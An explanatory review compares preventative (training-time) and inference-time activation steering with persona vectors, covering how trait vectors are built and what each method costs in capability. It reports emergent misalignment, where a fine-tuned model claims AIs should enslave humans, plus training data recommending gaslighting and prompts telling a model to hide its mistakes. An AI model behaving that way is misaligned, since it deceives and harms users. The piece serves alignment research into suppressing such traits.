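# Steering language models during training or at inference: what each costs in capability

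## How a trait vector is made and applied during training or at inference

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which are intermediate results it computes anew for each text. To change a model's behaviour, developers usually fine-tune it, which changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of example conversations. Activation steering instead adds a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs, which shifts the character of the output. Researchers have used the same vectors both to correct a model after fine-tuning and to prevent unwanted changes during fine-tuning, and the two uses seem to reduce general ability by different amounts.

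Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that are hard to predict from the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also began to assert that AIs should enslave humans and to praise Nazi ideology when users asked ordinary questions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data is called emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model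 learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples as well as from their content.

Developers often can't solve the problem by cleaning the data first. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, consider companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the data and the danger in it can be hard to see. In one of the datasets behind Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), wrong answers to school mathematics problems were enough to make a model malicious, sycophantic and prone to inventing facts. Sometimes the data is exactly what the developer wants the model to learn. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, point out that a true fact from after a model's training cutoff is, for the model, much like a made-up one. Training it on a thousand such facts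 may also teach it to state things it has no grounds for.

So the developer has to train on the data and either suppress the trait in the finished model or stop the model from learning it. In both cases, the model should still learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach and write sensible text.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Steering acts on a part of the network called the residual stream. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that most of these experiments use, has 28. For each token, the network carries a vector of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream is this running total, so the vector that reaches layer 21 includes everything the earlier layers added.

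Directions in such a space often correspond to recognisable concepts. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". A persona vector applies the same arithmetic to a character trait. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme automated its construction, so that a user need only supply the trait's name and a description. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow their recipe and spell out the details, here for the trait "evil":

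1. The model answers a set of questions that tend to bring the trait out. It answers each one under two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. One reads "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five more specific instructions. The other reads "You are a helpful assistant".
2. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second below 50, which discards the questions on which the model did not play its part.
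3. For each answer they keep, they record the residual stream at every layer and average it over the tokens of the response. They leave the tokens of the prompt out of the average.
4. They average over all the evil answers, average over all the others, and subtract.

The result is one vector per layer:

v = mean(h over trait answers) − mean(h over opposite answers)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer. Both groups answer the same questions, so whatever the answers share (the topic, the language, the general form of a reply) should mostly cancel, leaving the difference the trait makes. The vector v keeps the full length of this difference, so adding it once moves the residual stream by the average gap between evil and ordinary answers.

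Studies define "opposite" differently. The procedure in Lambert's textbook uses a second prompt written to suppress the trait, whereas Grant and colleagues use the neutral prompt described above. Two vectors called "evil" can therefore encode slightly different contrasts.

A difference of averages might only correlate with the trait, so researchers usually test the vector by adding it to an ordinary model and reading the output. When Anthropic did this, the model made unethical proposals with the evil vector, flattered the user with the sycophancy vector and invented information with the hallucination vector. The effect also grows with the vector's strength. In Lambert's illustration, a model with 0.5 times an evil vector added is still largely helpful but gives slightly less ethical advice. At 1.5 times it suggests manipulation and harm, and at 2.5 times it produces extreme content.

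The same check helps to pick a layer, since researchers commonly choose the one where steering changes behaviour most. That layer depends on the trait and the model. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 for both. They had no published choice to follow for a larger Qwen model with 48 layers, so they used layers 34 and 27, the same relative depths as in the smaller Qwen model, which they concede may not be the best.

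### Two uses with opposite signs

Inference-time steering leaves the fine-tuning alone and corrects the finished model while it generates text. At each token it generates, the code replaces

h → h − c·v

where c is the steering coefficient, a number the developer chooses (many papers write α or ε for it). Subtracting the vector of a bad trait pushes the model away from that trait.

Preventative steering happens during fine-tuning. In every forward pass, meaning every time the network processes a training example to see how well it predicts the text, the code replaces

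h → h + c·v

Training then updates the weights as usual, based on the network's prediction errors on the example, but keeps the vector fixed. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the vector and deploys the model without it.

The signs are easy to mix up because preventative steering adds the vector for the trait that the developer wants to avoid, whereas inference-time steering subtracts it. Inference-time steering changes the deployed model's activations on every token, even in answers where the trait would not have appeared, so a chemistry question gets the same subtraction as a request for flattery. Preventative steering is applied only during training, so any damage it does must be in the deployed model's weights. This is a reason to expect different side effects from the two methods, but it doesn't show which will be worse.

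Adding a bad trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Anthropic calls the method "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine". The explanation is that training changes the weights only as far as the data require. If a model with an evil character would predict the data more easily, training without steering will move the weights towards such a character. If the vector already supplies that character, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it.

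As a one-dimensional example, suppose the training data fit best when the residual stream contains an extra amount a of the trait, measured in units of v. Without steering, the weights end up supplying all of a. If c·v is added during training, they need to supply only a − c, and this is the amount that remains when the vector is removed afterward.

- If c equals a, the model has learned none of the trait. This is the case that Anthropic's account describes.
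- If c is larger than a, the remainder is negative, and the weights have learned to push against the trait. Kaczér and colleagues describe preventative steering in this way, as forcing the weights to shift away from the trait in order to compensate.

The vaccine analogy fits the second explanation better, because vaccination builds up a defence and merely relieving a model of pressure does not. The sketch is also much too simple, since a real network could fit the data through directions that v does not cover, and the trait could then get into the weights anyway. Grant and colleagues measured what happens to the training signal and found that relief from pressure is not a full explanation.

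### How the fine-tuning works

Nearly all the fine-tuning at issue here is cheap. Grant and colleagues use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Each large weight matrix W becomes

W + (α/r)·B·A

where A and B are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r, the width of the thin side, limits how complicated the change can be, and α is a fixed scaling number (unrelated to the steering coefficient). With r at 64 and α at 128, the product counts double.

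They attach such additions to all the network's linear modules and make three training passes through 4,681 evil conversations, which takes about 15 minutes on a single high-end processor. The steering vector adds very little to that time. Inference-time steering also takes little compute, but whoever runs the model has to apply it for as long as the model is in use, which is awkward if the developer hands the weights to somebody else.

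### What the scores measure

Three measurements recur throughout this research, two of them from a judge model.

The trait expression score runs from 0 to 100. The model answers 20 open-ended questions that tend to bring out the trait, ten times each, and a judge model rates all 200 responses against a written description of the trait. Grant and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, as do Chen and Arditi. Grant and colleagues score each response by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than using the number it prints. The published figure is the average over all the responses, whose individual scores can vary widely. One of Grant and colleagues' preventatively steered models had a mean evil score of about 33, but 30% of its responses scored 50 or more, and its answers to a single question about conflict between groups ranged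 from 0 to 90.

The coherence score comes from a separate rubric for whether a response is well formed and fits the question, regardless of its morality. A model that Grant and colleagues fine-tuned with no protection answered the same question with advice on exploiting the weaker group, and the judge scored the answer 100 for evil and 92 for coherence. The coherence score is needed because a broken model can also get a low evil score. When Grant and colleagues ran preventative steering with a coefficient of 100 instead of their usual 2, the evil score was 0.3 or less, but the coherence score was 0 because the model produced only fragments of words and code. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search for the layer and coefficient that give the highest trait expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

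Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has a correct option, so scoring needs no judge. The comparison began when Anthropic reported that inference-time steering lowered the MMLU score and that preventative steering barely changed it.

However, *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering can badly degrade the text a model generates without this showing in its MMLU score. This is plausible, because choosing an answer option is much easier than writing several sound paragraphs. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model learned what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so Chen and Arditi tested that separately by asking about each new fact in wording that wasn't in the training data.

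### Why coefficients do not carry over between studies

Grant and colleagues add the vector only at the 20th layer, while Chen and Arditi steer at all layers. Both report coefficients of similar size, but a coefficient of 2 means a very different amount of steering in the two set-ups.

The reason lies in the running total. Whatever the code adds at layer 5 is still in the residual stream at layer 6, and at layer 7, and so on. Suppose for simplicity that the layers passed the stream along unchanged. Adding c times each layer's own vector would then leave layer 20 with

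c·(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₀)

where one-layer steering would have given it c·v₂₀. Yet v₂₀ is by construction the whole gap between trait and opposite at that depth, including whatever the earlier layers contributed, so the all-layer version counts the same shift many times over. Grant and colleagues warn of this compounding in the one experiment where they steer every layer. A researcher can avoid it by adding at each layer only the increment over the layer before, v₂₀ − v₁₉ for example, in which case the sum collapses back to v₂₀. Real layers do transform what they receive, so no fixed factor converts one kind of coefficient into the other.

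Size matters too. The numbers in the residual stream are much larger at some depths than at others, and they differ between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The remedy there is to express the dose as a fraction of the activation's own length:

h → h + α·‖h‖·v̂

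where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one and ‖h‖ is the length of h. A value of 0.1 then means a push one tenth as long as the activation itself, at any layer of any model. The persona-vector studies do not do this; they multiply the raw vector.

Coefficient scales can differ widely between papers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steers at all layers, and its responses turned to gibberish once the coefficient passed 0.4. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors* steers at one layer and searches coefficients from 1 to 5. The number of layers can't be isolated as the cause of this difference, because the first study also builds its vectors differently and adds them only at the last token of the input.

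Even when one team tests both methods with the same vectors at the same layers, equal coefficients may not suppress a trait equally, because subtracting 2·v from a finished model is a different operation from adding 2·v throughout hundreds of weight updates. A fair test requires raising each coefficient until both methods reduce trait expression to the same level, and only then comparing the model's remaining abilities. This is called matched suppression, and it requires both methods to start from the same problem. Tang and colleagues apply inference-time steering to the original models, which had not been trained on the bad data and scored between 4 and 34 for the traits, but they apply preventative steering during fine-tuning that otherwise raises the scores to between 89 and 100. They acknowledge that no choice of coefficients can produce equal trait expression under these two conditions.

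## Experiments that apply the same vectors both ways

In August 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of the two methods on the same harmful training data. Its researchers generated datasets that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and used them to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model of similar size from Meta. They steered some copies during training, which is called preventative steering, and others only afterwards, at inference.

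Some of these datasets show the trait openly. In an example that Grant and colleagues reprint from the most intense "evil" set, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them from anyone who might disagree. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this set without protection brought its evil score to about 92. Other datasets, such as the one of wrong mathematics answers, contain only mistakes.

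Both methods reduced the traits. Inference-time steering also hurt the model's abilities, as Anthropic had seen steering do in earlier work, whereas preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation" in the MMLU score.

Anthropic published these results as curves of trait expression and MMLU against the steering coefficient. The announcement doesn't give a pair of coefficients at which the two methods suppress a trait equally, and "little-to-no" is imprecise. One reader disputed the claim, citing a case in which a coefficient of 1.0 cut the evil score from about 90 to about 50 but also cut MMLU from about 58 to about 50. The reader didn't say which method produced those numbers. The claim fails for that dataset if it was preventative steering, but if it was subtraction, the numbers are an example of the damage Anthropic describes.

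The datasets also limit what this experiment can show. They contain very little that a developer would want a model to learn, so a method that blocked all learning would have looked perfect, with no bad trait and an unchanged MMLU score. To tell whether a method blocks only the bad trait, researchers need training data that also teaches something useful.

### Teaching a model a thousand new facts

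Chen and Arditi provided such data in a September 2025 follow-up. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 short question-and-answer conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these 20,000 conversations, then tested it with a newly worded question about each fact.

The original model answered 6% of these questions correctly, since some later events can be guessed from earlier ones. After plain fine-tuning, it answered 93% correctly. The training also made the model more likely to make things up, as Chen and Arditi had predicted. They then applied the hallucination vector with both steering methods, at all layers and over a range of coefficients, and looked for the strength at which the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20.

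Inference-time steering needed a coefficient of 2.0 to get there, and at that strength the model answered only 37% of the new-fact questions correctly. Preventative steering needed 1.25, and accuracy was 79%. Plain fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 87 points to 93%, so the model kept 36% of that gain under inference-time steering and 84% under preventative steering. Inference-time steering also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every coefficient tested.

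The model loses 14 points with preventative steering and 56 with the other method, which supports preventative steering as the better of the two. It still triples the share of questions the model gets wrong, from 7% to 21%, though Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor. A company that fine-tunes a model to teach it facts would notice about 140 more missing facts in every thousand.

The gap between 37% and 79% is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, because with 1,000 questions the standard error on each figure is about 1.5 points. That error doesn't include variation between fine-tuning runs. The matching is also less precise, since the hallucination score is based on only 20 different questions. A somewhat different match would shift both accuracy figures, but the match would have to be badly off to explain the 42-point gap.

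It's less clear what the 56-point drop in accuracy consists of. Steering at inference doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned in fine-tuning, and switching the vector off would bring accuracy back to 93%. Chen and Arditi nonetheless describe this kind of steering as hindering the retention of new facts. The model may well be declining to answer. The subtracted vector represents a readiness to state things without good grounds, and a fact the model met only in a brief fine-tuning run might be treated as one of those things. Subtracting the vector could then turn a correct answer into "I don't know", which the accuracy measure counts as wrong.

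Preventative steering affects how training changes the weights, so its 14-point shortfall may come from facts the model never learned, or from facts it learned but doesn't state. Sorting the failed answers into refusals and errors would help distinguish these possibilities. The difference between refusals and errors also matters to users, since a model that says it doesn't know about a recent event does less harm than one that gets it wrong.

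Chen and Arditi argue that new facts cause hallucination by turning the model into a different kind of assistant, one that says things it isn't sure of. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the errors to damage to existing knowledge. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect. The name's appearance should matter if similar entries in memory interfere with each other, but not if the model's character has changed in general.

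The two accounts may both be right, because they concern different errors. Chen and Arditi's hallucination score comes from open questions that invite invention, while the Bergadena experiment looks at facts the model used to know. Self-distillation, the remedy offered with the second account, penalises the model during fine-tuning when its outputs drift from what they were before. It lets the model learn new facts while keeping hallucinations about old ones low, and it needs no trait vector. Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering only with subtraction at all layers, so their study does not show whether steering works better than self-distillation.

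### Steering when there is nothing to prevent

A developer who can't tell whether a dataset is harmful would have to use preventative steering as a precaution, sometimes on harmless data. Steering toward a bad trait while training on good data could itself do damage. Chen and Arditi tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three datasets. The first contains mistaken medical answers and induces the bad traits. The second contains correct medical answers. The third contains answers the model wrote itself, so training on it should not change the model's output at all.

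Without steering, neither harmless dataset gave the model a bad trait. With preventative steering, the evil score stayed close to zero. The sycophancy and hallucination scores started higher, and steering lowered both to about zero. MMLU barely changed.

The drop in sycophancy and hallucination is consistent with the weights having learned to counteract the vector during training and still doing so after it was removed. If preventative steering only relieved pressure on the weights to learn the trait, the scores should have stayed the same. The model was trained on answers it wrote itself, which show no more of the trait than it already has, so the amount a in the earlier one-dimensional sketch is zero and there was no pressure to relieve.

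So the precaution does change a model trained on clean data. The change looks like an improvement, but it might not be one in every respect. A model can score near zero on hallucination by avoiding definite answers, even to questions it could have answered, and a multiple-choice test like MMLU is unlikely to reveal this.

The researchers had earlier given preliminary numbers in reply to a reader of the original announcement, who suggested that steering on a normal dataset was more likely to hurt performance. They had trained on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector with a coefficient of 3.0, which was enough to eliminate evil when training on wrong medical answers. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 for the model fine-tuned without steering and 72.4 for the original model. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering, so steering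 did not interfere with the medical training.

Fine-tuning on correct medical answers lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.6 points, but adding an evil vector during training prevented nearly all of that loss, leaving the score at 68.8. The researchers did not explain this odd result, which comes from one vector at one strength on one dataset. The vector might absorb some change in style that the medical data would otherwise force on the weights, in which case it would not matter that the vector was an *evil* one. Repeating the run with a random vector of the same length would be an easy way to test this.

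Whatever the cause, fine-tuning changes MMLU scores by itself, so the apparent effect of steering on capability depends on the baseline. In this experiment, the model trained with preventative steering scored 0.1 points lower than the original model but 3.5 points higher than the model fine-tuned without steering.

Tang and colleagues found the same effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their MMLU scores under preventative steering range from 58.0 to 62.9 across two sets of runs, one on sycophancy data and one on hallucination data. Within each set, changing the coefficient moved the score by at most 2.1 points. Because the scores span 4.9 points overall, the ranges of the two sets can't overlap. The choice of training data must therefore have shifted the score before any steering took place. A study that reports only MMLU under preventative steering mixes this shift with the effect of the vector,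 and it needs the unsteered fine-tuned model's score to separate them.

### Comparing the methods at equal suppression

The fact study is the most informative of these experiments because Chen and Arditi compare the methods at matched suppression. Without that matching, a method can appear to preserve capability only because it is weak. In Tang and colleagues' runs on Llama with hallucination data, preventative steering at their highest coefficient, 3, still left the trait score at 94.6 out of 100. MMLU held steady, but because the vector hardly affected the trait, this is little evidence of how much capability the model would lose if the trait were suppressed.

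Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, give the idea a formula. They study models whose weights have been compressed to save memory, and they ask whether steering such a model costs more ability than steering the full version. Since the same coefficient can have different effects on the two, they first find the coefficient c\* at which each one reaches a chosen change in behaviour, and then compute

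cost = capability(0) − capability(c\*)

In the fact study, capability is accuracy on the new facts, and capability(0) is the 93% from plain fine-tuning. Inference-time steering at c\* = 2.0 gives 37% accuracy, a loss of 56 points. Preventative steering at c\* = 1.25 gives 79%, a loss of 14 points.

Bhandari and Wade also found that matching can go wrong. When they steered models to reason more briefly, they could shorten the reasoning by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output abruptly collapsed. Their original rule set the target effect as a fraction of the largest effect on the curve. For shortening, the largest effect came from models that had broken down and were producing almost nothing, so the rule matched the models on a kind of failure. They fixed the rule by excluding every coefficient at which more than 10% of responses failed.

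Trait scores are open to the same mistake, and the three measures in the fact study do not include coherence. Chen and Arditi remark that inference-time steering tends to break the model, so some of the drop in hallucination at a coefficient of 2.0 could come from damaged answers. If so, the two models being compared have the same score but behave differently, and the true c\* for inference-time steering might not exist, because no coefficient may both remove the hallucinations and leave the text intact. Inference-time steering would then look worse than a loss of 56 points suggests. Requiring a minimum coherence score for both methods would settle whether this is the case.

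One can also match methods on how much harmless learning they block, then compare how well they suppress the bad trait. Grant and colleagues do this for preventative steering and inoculation prompting, in which the developer fine-tunes with a prompt that asks for the bad trait and drops the prompt afterwards. They rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model ought to pick up, and chose strengths at which it picked up about half of the capitalisation under each method. The evil score was then 37.5 with preventative steering and 31.5 with inoculation prompting, against 91.9 with no protection. The same design would suit the fact study, where one could let each method lose 14 points of new-fact accuracy and compare how much hallucination each removes.

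Either kind of matching compares the methods at a single point. Chen and Arditi compare them at full suppression, where the hallucination score returns to its original level, which is a demanding target. A developer might settle for removing half of the extra hallucination, and the gap in accuracy could then be much smaller, or larger. The sweeps over coefficients already provide the data to plot accuracy against hallucination, with one line per method. That plot would show whether preventative steering is better at every level of suppression or only when the target is strict.

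Even at matched hallucination scores, the comparison is unfair if one method is tested in a poor version. The fact study tests only one form of inference-time steering, a blunt subtraction at all layers. *Steering at the Source* describes a gentler alternative that acts on a few selected components within the layers and reduces coherence much less. If a method of that kind kept 70% of the new facts at the same hallucination score, most of the advantage of preventative steering in this experiment would disappear. The 42-point gap applies only to these two implementations, and others could produce a larger or smaller one.

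MMLU can also miss the effect of steering completely if the vector acts on a single token. Bhandari and Wade's MMLU scores stayed flat when they steered one token but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered every token. Both 2025 studies rely on MMLU to measure general ability, and both use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Grant and colleagues have since confirmed on further models that traits are suppressed, which is only half of the original claim.

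### The same asymmetry with a different kind of vector

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, test whether a vector unrelated to bad character can also help during training and hurt at inference. (This is a different Chen from the co-author of the fact study.) They wanted to make models better at fine-tuning tasks such as mathematics. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer, and subtracted the second from the first. They averaged these differences to get a vector that points from the model's natural way of answering towards the style of answer in the training data.

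They added this vector at one middle layer, with a coefficient of 0.5, in two set-ups that used the same original model and the same data. In the first, they added it during fine-tuning and removed it for the test. In the second, they fine-tuned without it and added it during the test. The accuracies below are percentages. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH is a set of competition problems. In the last two rows, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the training answers.

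| Model and data | Plain fine-tuning | Vector during training | Vector at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 59.1 | 62.9 (+3.7) | 44.4 (−14.7) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 24.6 | 27.0 (+2.4) | 19.6 (−5.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.9 | 80.1 (+3.3) | 71.9 (−5.0) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 81.7 (+1.7) | 77.0 (−3.0) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K, answers by Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 67.6 (+1.7) | 63.5 (−2.3) |
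| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, answers by Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 31.2 (+10.0) | 10.8 (−10.4) |

In all six cases the vector helped during training and hurt at inference, though some of the gains are modest. The table uses the same averaged vector in both columns. Chen and colleagues' own side-by-side comparison shows larger gains for the first four rows, but its training figures for those rows come from a variant that rotates the activations and uses a separate vector for each example. Each result here comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated some of their experiments three times, scores from plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, so a gain of 1.7 could easily be luck, but six results in the same direction are less likely to be.

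They also tried leaving the vector on in a model trained with it. The model did worse than it did with the vector removed, even though leaving the vector on matched the training conditions. Chen and colleagues think that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers during training, so the weights can learn what makes the answers correct, and that adding it again at test time only disturbs the activations. This is close to Anthropic's account of preventative steering, in which the vector supplies evil rather than style.

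Their controls show that steering during training can also reduce capability. When they replaced the vectors with random ones, accuracy on GSM8K fell 4.3 points below plain fine-tuning. When they added the proper vector at every layer, at the strength that had worked for one layer, training collapsed, and the model gave an empty or truncated final answer to about 92% of the test problems. The benefit depends on the vector's direction and on how much steering is applied, so the flat MMLU curves in the persona-vector studies apply only to the vectors and strengths tested there.

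There are good reasons not to read the table as a measure of how much inference-time steering harms capability. Chen and colleagues add the vector in both set-ups, whereas the persona-vector studies add it in training and subtract it at inference. They also say they don't claim their vector is a good one for inference-time use. There is no unwanted trait for it to suppress, so the two columns can't be compared at equal levels of suppression, and the last column shows the harm from steering that nobody would have a reason to apply.

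Inference-time steering can also leave capability almost unchanged. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) compares steering at different stages on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Steering the finished model moved its average mathematics score from 25.5 to 25.8, and steering the model before this training moved it from 18.7 to 18.9. Steering during training, to make the model explore more varied solutions, raised the finished model's score from 25.5 to 30.3. A vector that changes the score so little at inference may be harmless because it affects only the behavior it targets or because it is too weak to have much effect, and we can't tell which from a mathematics score alone.

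## Measurements of what inference-time steering costs

Published estimates of the capability lost to inference-time steering range from no measurable loss to the loss of almost all of a model's knowledge. Anthropic's researchers saw MMLU scores fall when they steered finished models with persona vectors, but other implementations may not lower them. The loss depends on how large the vector is, which tokens it is added to, and whether the code adds it everywhere or only where the activations look wrong. The measured loss also depends on the test, because some tests barely detect it.

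### Contrastive vectors at modest doses

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found small losses in capability when steering six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. It used Contrastive Activation Addition, which resembles the method for persona vectors but builds each vector from multiple-choice questions. Each question is written out twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the trait and once ending in a letter that doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the activations at the two letters, averaged over many questions.

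They added each vector at a single layer, multiplied by 1.5 or −1.5, and tested the steered models on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The table covers three vectors (for self-awareness, short-sighted reward seeking and opposition to LGBTQ rights), each in both directions.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | Largest change in TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 0.0 |
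| Gemma-7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues describe the changes as "typically below 5%" and conclude that steering preserves general ability, but some of the scores can't support that conclusion. Gemma scores 22.0 on MMLU in every condition, below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The Qwen models' TriviaQA scores change by less than a tenth of a point under every vector, although even weak steering should change a few answers. The vectors may not have affected the outputs that the test scores.

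Before steering, Qwen2.5-7B scores 20 points below the smaller Qwen model and far below the 72.4 that the persona-vector researchers measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering then raises its score by as much as 12.3 points. Since a self-awareness vector can't teach a model subjects such as chemistry, it probably made the model answer more often in a form that the scoring accepted.

Llama-2-7B scored lower under all three vectors in both directions, by 6.0 points on average. If the trait itself caused the drop, reversing the vector should have raised the score, so the damage probably comes from moving the activations far in any direction. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about 1.5 points. The same vectors were strong enough to change how often the models complied with harmful requests.

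It is also unclear how much the model was steered on the MMLU questions. Li and colleagues say in one passage that they add the vector to the tokens of the prompt, and in another that they add it to every position after the prompt. With the second placement, the vector would have little effect on a test scored from a single answer letter.

### A constant vector and two adaptive methods

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered along the same direction in three ways, mostly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used a malicious system prompt to instruct the model to hide its own mistakes from the user or to be cold towards people in distress, then tested whether steering could restore its honesty or compassion.

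To find the direction for honesty, they had the model answer 50 scenarios under an honest and a dishonest prompt, and averaged the activations over each response. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The steering direction v̂ is the unit vector at right angles to that boundary. For any token, the projection

ρ = ⟨h, v̂⟩

is a single number for how far the activation h lies along this direction. The classifier counts the token as honest if ρ is above a threshold m. The three methods use this number differently:

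1. Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient ignores it. The code replaces h with h + α·g·v̂ at every token, where g is the gap between the average honest and the average dishonest projection. This is the kind of constant vector that the persona-vector studies use.
2. Steer-to-Target-Projection acts only if ρ is below m, and then replaces h with h + (s − ρ)·v̂. Every token it touches lands on the same target s = μ + α·σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest projections.
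3. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection also acts only below m, but replaces h with h + 2α(m − ρ)·v̂. With α at 1, the token lands as far above the threshold as it was below.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0, honest responses average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, dishonest ones average −5, and α is 1.

| Projection before steering | Constant | Target | Mirror |
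|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (clearly dishonest) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 (borderline) | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 (already honest) | 14 | 4 | 4 |

The constant vector moves the token that needed no correction to 14, far outside the range of honest text. Both adaptive methods leave that token unchanged. They differ most on the borderline token, which the target method moves by 7 and the mirror method by 2.

For each method, Herbster and colleagues looked for the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence to at least 90% of its normal value. They settled on layer 26 of 80 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

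| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

At higher coefficients than these, the constant vector destroys the model's performance. With compassion steering, MMLU falls below 25, the level of guessing.

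Adaptive steering doesn't always preserve more capability than adding a constant vector. When steering for honesty, the target method lost about 16 points and the constant vector about 13. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to how Llama represents ordinary text. Exam questions and other neutral prompts project near or below the honesty threshold, so the method corrects them as if they were dishonest. The correction is very large because the coefficient of 36 puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. (This is less extreme than it sounds, because averages over whole responses vary less than single tokens do.) The target method moves a neutral token just below the threshold all the way to the target, whereas the mirror method barely moves it.

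The mirror method loses little capability when steering for honesty partly because it corrects honesty less. It restored the honesty score to 62, while the other two methods reached 75 and 77. It did so with a coefficient of 4, the highest that Herbster and colleagues tried, so its capability loss at a score of 75 is unknown. The compassion results are a fairer comparison because the trait scores are closer together, at 71, 75 and 78. In that test, the mirror method lost 0.1 points of MMLU, the target method about 4 and the constant vector about 7, which is decent evidence that leaving tokens unchanged when they need no correction preserves capability.

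On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved capability even with honesty steering, but it restored honesty only to 66, compared with 80 for the constant vector. Whether ordinary text falls on the wrong side of the threshold evidently depends on the model, so a developer would have to check.

With a constant vector, Herbster and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model lost 13 points, while Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5, most likely because Herbster and colleagues steered more strongly. In both studies the vector is as long as the gap between its two sets of examples. Li and colleagues multiplied it by at most 1.5, but Herbster and colleagues needed 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion because a system prompt was pushing the model the other way. The comparison is rough, since the gap is defined differently in the two studies.

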